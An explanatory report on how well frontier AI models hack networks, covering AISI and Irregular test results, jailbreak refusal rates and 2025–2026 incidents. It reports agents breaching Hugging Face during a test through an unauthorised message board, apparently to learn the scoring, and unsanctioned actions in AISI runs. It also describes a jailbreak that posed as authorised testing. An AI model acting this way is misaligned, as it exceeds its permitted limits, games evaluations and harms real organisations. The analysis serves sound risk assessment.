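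How much detection matters depends on the attacker. One alert can end the operation of a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year, but a criminal who tries many companies loses little when one of them shuts the agent out. Suppose each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and one in 20 succeeds, a rate invented for this example. Each success then costs about $3,400, and the 19 failed attempts barely affect the criminal's budget. A low success rate per target should therefore do little to reassure defenders as a group.

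### Cloud services and untidy networks

Zero Energy left out cloud services, but AISI's exercise on its own platform suggests that models can attack them too. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model linked five separate steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

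The exercise involved a single platform, and the agent started inside it. It is still evidence against the idea that models succeed only on simulations, because AISI's staff had created the weakness by accident and didn't know it was there. AISI has since fixed it.

Real networks are also less tidy than simulated ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If he is right, that difference makes the test results understate the danger to those companies, although the range's lack of a security team has the opposite effect.

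### Safeguards on the public versions

OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

That would still be a high share if an attacker could keep trying, because ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). But real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. After the Zero Energy results, the company pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the released model has stricter safeguards and that customers need extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber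 testini beş saatte*.

Safeguards may not hold attackers back for long. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, and people who download such models can remove their safeguards.

### The attacker's skill and aims

Many serious attackers are already skilled. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC believes state-linked attackers were behind about three-quarters of them. These attackers could choose to use a model just for the slow parts of an intrusion, and testing a model on its own doesn't show much about how much time that would save them.

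A range also has one objective, and an agent that misses it fails. A real attacker may profit from a partial intrusion, for example by selling the access, or may want only to cause disruption. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale.

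### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can point out that AISI has never reported a model beating a human security team. No one was monitoring the targets, and the models had no safeguards of their own that an attacker would need to bypass. The individual tasks also have known solutions, while a real network may have no way in.

Evidence from real attacks gives the sceptic some support. None of the AI use that the NCSC observed in these attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's 2026 Annual Review by the trade association techUK. In the sceptic's view, AISI's scores measure the part of hacking that is easiest to automate, and could reach 100% without making much difference to a well-run organisation.

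The argument is much stronger for well-run organisations than for others. Many companies have nobody watching their networks at night, so an unwatched test network is realistic for them. The Annual Review also covers only September 2025 to August 2026, a period that ended just before GPT-6 Astra came out.

### The case that the scores are too low

The opposing argument is that AISI's capped tests may underestimate what a criminal could do. Low token caps, simple scaffolds and the lack of a human partner all lower the scores, and an attacker can change all three. Monitoring and other defences hinder real attackers, but they vary between targets, and attackers often choose their targets. A criminal can use the best set-up they can assemble against the weakest network worth attacking, whereas the capped tests use a basic set-up on tasks of every difficulty.

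Some attackers already use more than a basic scaffold. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors have told the NCSC about attacks involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which are designed for authorised security testing and connect AI models to conventional hacking tools. Human help also seems to matter. In the exercise on its own platform, AISI got more conclusive results from the methods that took more human effort.

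There is probably a limit to what an agent can achieve with more tokens. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and an intruder usually can't check whether a defender has noticed it. An agent could use 50 million tokens perfecting an exploit without learning whether anyone saw its first attempt. Raising the token cap may therefore increase scores for breaking in much more than it improves an agent's ability to stay hidden.

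### The NCSC's position in December 2026

Haigh takes a position between the two in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post he wrote to accompany the Zero Energy results. He warns against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. He adds that they aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

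Haigh also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). He means particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC publishes for more important organisations. He thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

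These statements are compatible because "any hardened organization" means every such organization, so Haigh leaves open that a model could defeat some. He also gives no number for the "proportion" of networks at risk, which could be 2% or 40%. Help Net Security reports that he based this judgement on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That experience is relevant, but nobody has tested the models on a representative sample of British companies.

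The reasoning seems to be that a model able to defeat a fairly secure network could also defeat a less secure one. This is sensible but assumes the less secure network is easier in every way that matters. A company with old software and one alert administrator may be easier to enter than Zero Energy but harder to stay in for 15 hours. "Perhaps likely" seems about right for a claim that depends on this assumption.

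Haigh advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis dating from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also wants them to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and to fix flaws in the rest within hours. He says this advice has become more urgent but isn't new.

### Irregular's tests on real software

Better evidence would come from targets that nobody designed for the test. Irregular came close to this when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and gives the model an objective Irregular can verify.

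| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a product's maker. One was in a widely used database system and let the model run its own code on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that contains such attacks. With the sandbox on, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

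Irregular graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The grades therefore don't match how difficult the challenges were for these models, except that neither solved an Elite challenge. The total is easier to interpret, and it rose two-and-a-half-fold on the same set of challenges.

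Irregular also ran 22 smaller challenges in three areas:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average in two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must have been about evasion. It was much better than its predecessor at breaking things but hardly better at avoiding detection. With so few challenges, the test could have missed a small improvement in evasion, but a large one is unlikely.

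The 52% is an average over separate challenges, not the chance that an intruder goes unnoticed. If an attack required the model to get past three independent defences, each at that rate, it would succeed about 14% of the time (0.52^3 ≈ 0.14). The chance would be much higher against a single defence, or one that nobody was checking.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets", a term it doesn't define. The same model defeated Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every completed run. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Zero Energy's defences were incomplete.

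Irregular is also not completely independent, since it worked with OpenAI on this assessment and earlier helped AISI build the harder part of the narrow cyber suite. But its targets are real products, so the results don't depend on how well AISI designs its tasks.

### What the government found in its own code

In spring 2026 the best models had just become much better at AISI's tests, and the government wanted to know whether these models could find flaws in its own software. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and NCSC, describes how staff from nine government organisations met weekly to scan code that their departments had already made public. One team passed each suspected flaw through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. Another ran conventional scanning programs first and gave the results to a model as leads.

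The teams spent £13,000 on tokens and recorded 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical and could have let an attacker bypass a login or run code on a government system. The models also traced weaknesses from one service to another, which the departments say traditional scanners can't do.

The 407 findings don't amount to 407 ways into government systems, because departments already knew about some of them and had other protections in place. Departments have fixed all the critical ones, though the case study doesn't give their number, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses. The token bill excludes the salaries of the people who checked the results. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, reading source code was the easiest method to start but became the most labour-intensive, because sorting real flaws from false alarms took so much of its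 best engineers' time.

DSIT and the NCSC warn that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws. Their results suggest that recent models can find them, at least when people check the models' work. An attacker could have read the same public code at a similar price, and would need only one serious flaw that the departments had missed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

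Some of the best evidence on what people can do with these models comes from real attacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

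Claude's share of the work is a poor measure of its skill, because people chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents, and got round the safeguards by telling the model it was doing authorised security testing. Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025, when the best models were completing about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks. A model with middling scores was therefore useful to a skilled team, which supports the argument that testing models without a human partner understates the danger.

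The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved much less human direction. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026 while taking a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, coordinating through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

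The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case of AI agents breaking into a real company without a person telling them to. It shows that having to gain initial access and work on live systems doesn't always stop them. But few criminals could run hundreds of the most capable agents at once, and Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew who was responsible. In AISI's own tests that month, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, but AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm.

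Evidence about criminals and hostile states is less detailed. When the government announced a national AI defence programme in July 2026, the NCSC hadn't yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin links the rise partly to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

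The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for AI after the warnings. The timing fits AISI's results, since open models would have been expected to catch up with the leading models of spring 2026 at about this time, but that doesn't prove the two are connected.

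The NCSC says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the frameworks gave them only tools a typical attacker would have. The changes were in speed, persistence and cost. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's finding that models are much better at exploiting flaws than at hiding. The NCSC warns, however, that future frameworks may be stealthier.

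The most prominent case is also one of the least certain. On 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion. According to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026), the department later described "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". It took online services down as a precaution, and many were still unavailable five days later. It has found no evidence that anyone took customers' data, and payments continued.

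Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee the attack was AI-enabled. His office said only that the attack's "speed and nature" suggested AI tools. Speed is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. The government hasn't said whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

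ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that Canada's government made a similar claim on the same day about a breach of its export-permit system. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that neither government has published evidence of how the attackers used AI. These cases therefore can't yet confirm or contradict AISI's scores. The DWP attack does show that an intrusion can disrupt public services for days without any sign that the attackers got what they wanted.

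### Reading "50% of apprentice-level tasks"

Suppose a company that runs garden centres had a security review that found six weaknesses a junior tester could exploit. If AI can complete 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, it does not follow that an AI attacker would exploit three of those weaknesses, or that the company has a 50% chance of a breach.

The 50% is an average over AISI's tasks, and the company's weaknesses may be easier or harder for a model than those. Even if a model had exactly a 50% chance with each of the six, and the results were independent, the risk would depend on how the weaknesses fit together:

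- If any one of them lets an attacker in, the model has about a 98% chance of getting in (1 − 0.5^6).
- If the attacker has to exploit all six in turn, the chance is about 2% (0.5^6).

The same headline figure could therefore mean that an intrusion is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Neither calculation allows for retries, which would help the attacker, or for an administrator who notices the first attempt and disconnects the server.

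The company can reasonably conclude that by late 2025 the best models had many of the separate skills of someone with one to three years' experience in security. It should also assume that defenders are now worse off, because the best score passed 85% in April 2026 and open models have been improving too. The company can no longer justify leaving any of the six weaknesses alone on the grounds that few people would bother to look for them. An agent can cheaply look for all six, both there and at every other garden centre in the country.

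The figure doesn't show whether an AI intruder could stay hidden on the company's network or what it could do after getting in. It also doesn't mean the company is safe from more advanced attacks, since the best models now complete most of AISI's expert-level tasks too.

To find out its risk, the company would have to test its own network with its usual monitoring switched on. The government's search of its code cost about £1,400 in tokens for each organisation that took part. For a small company, the harder part may be finding someone who can tell which results matter.
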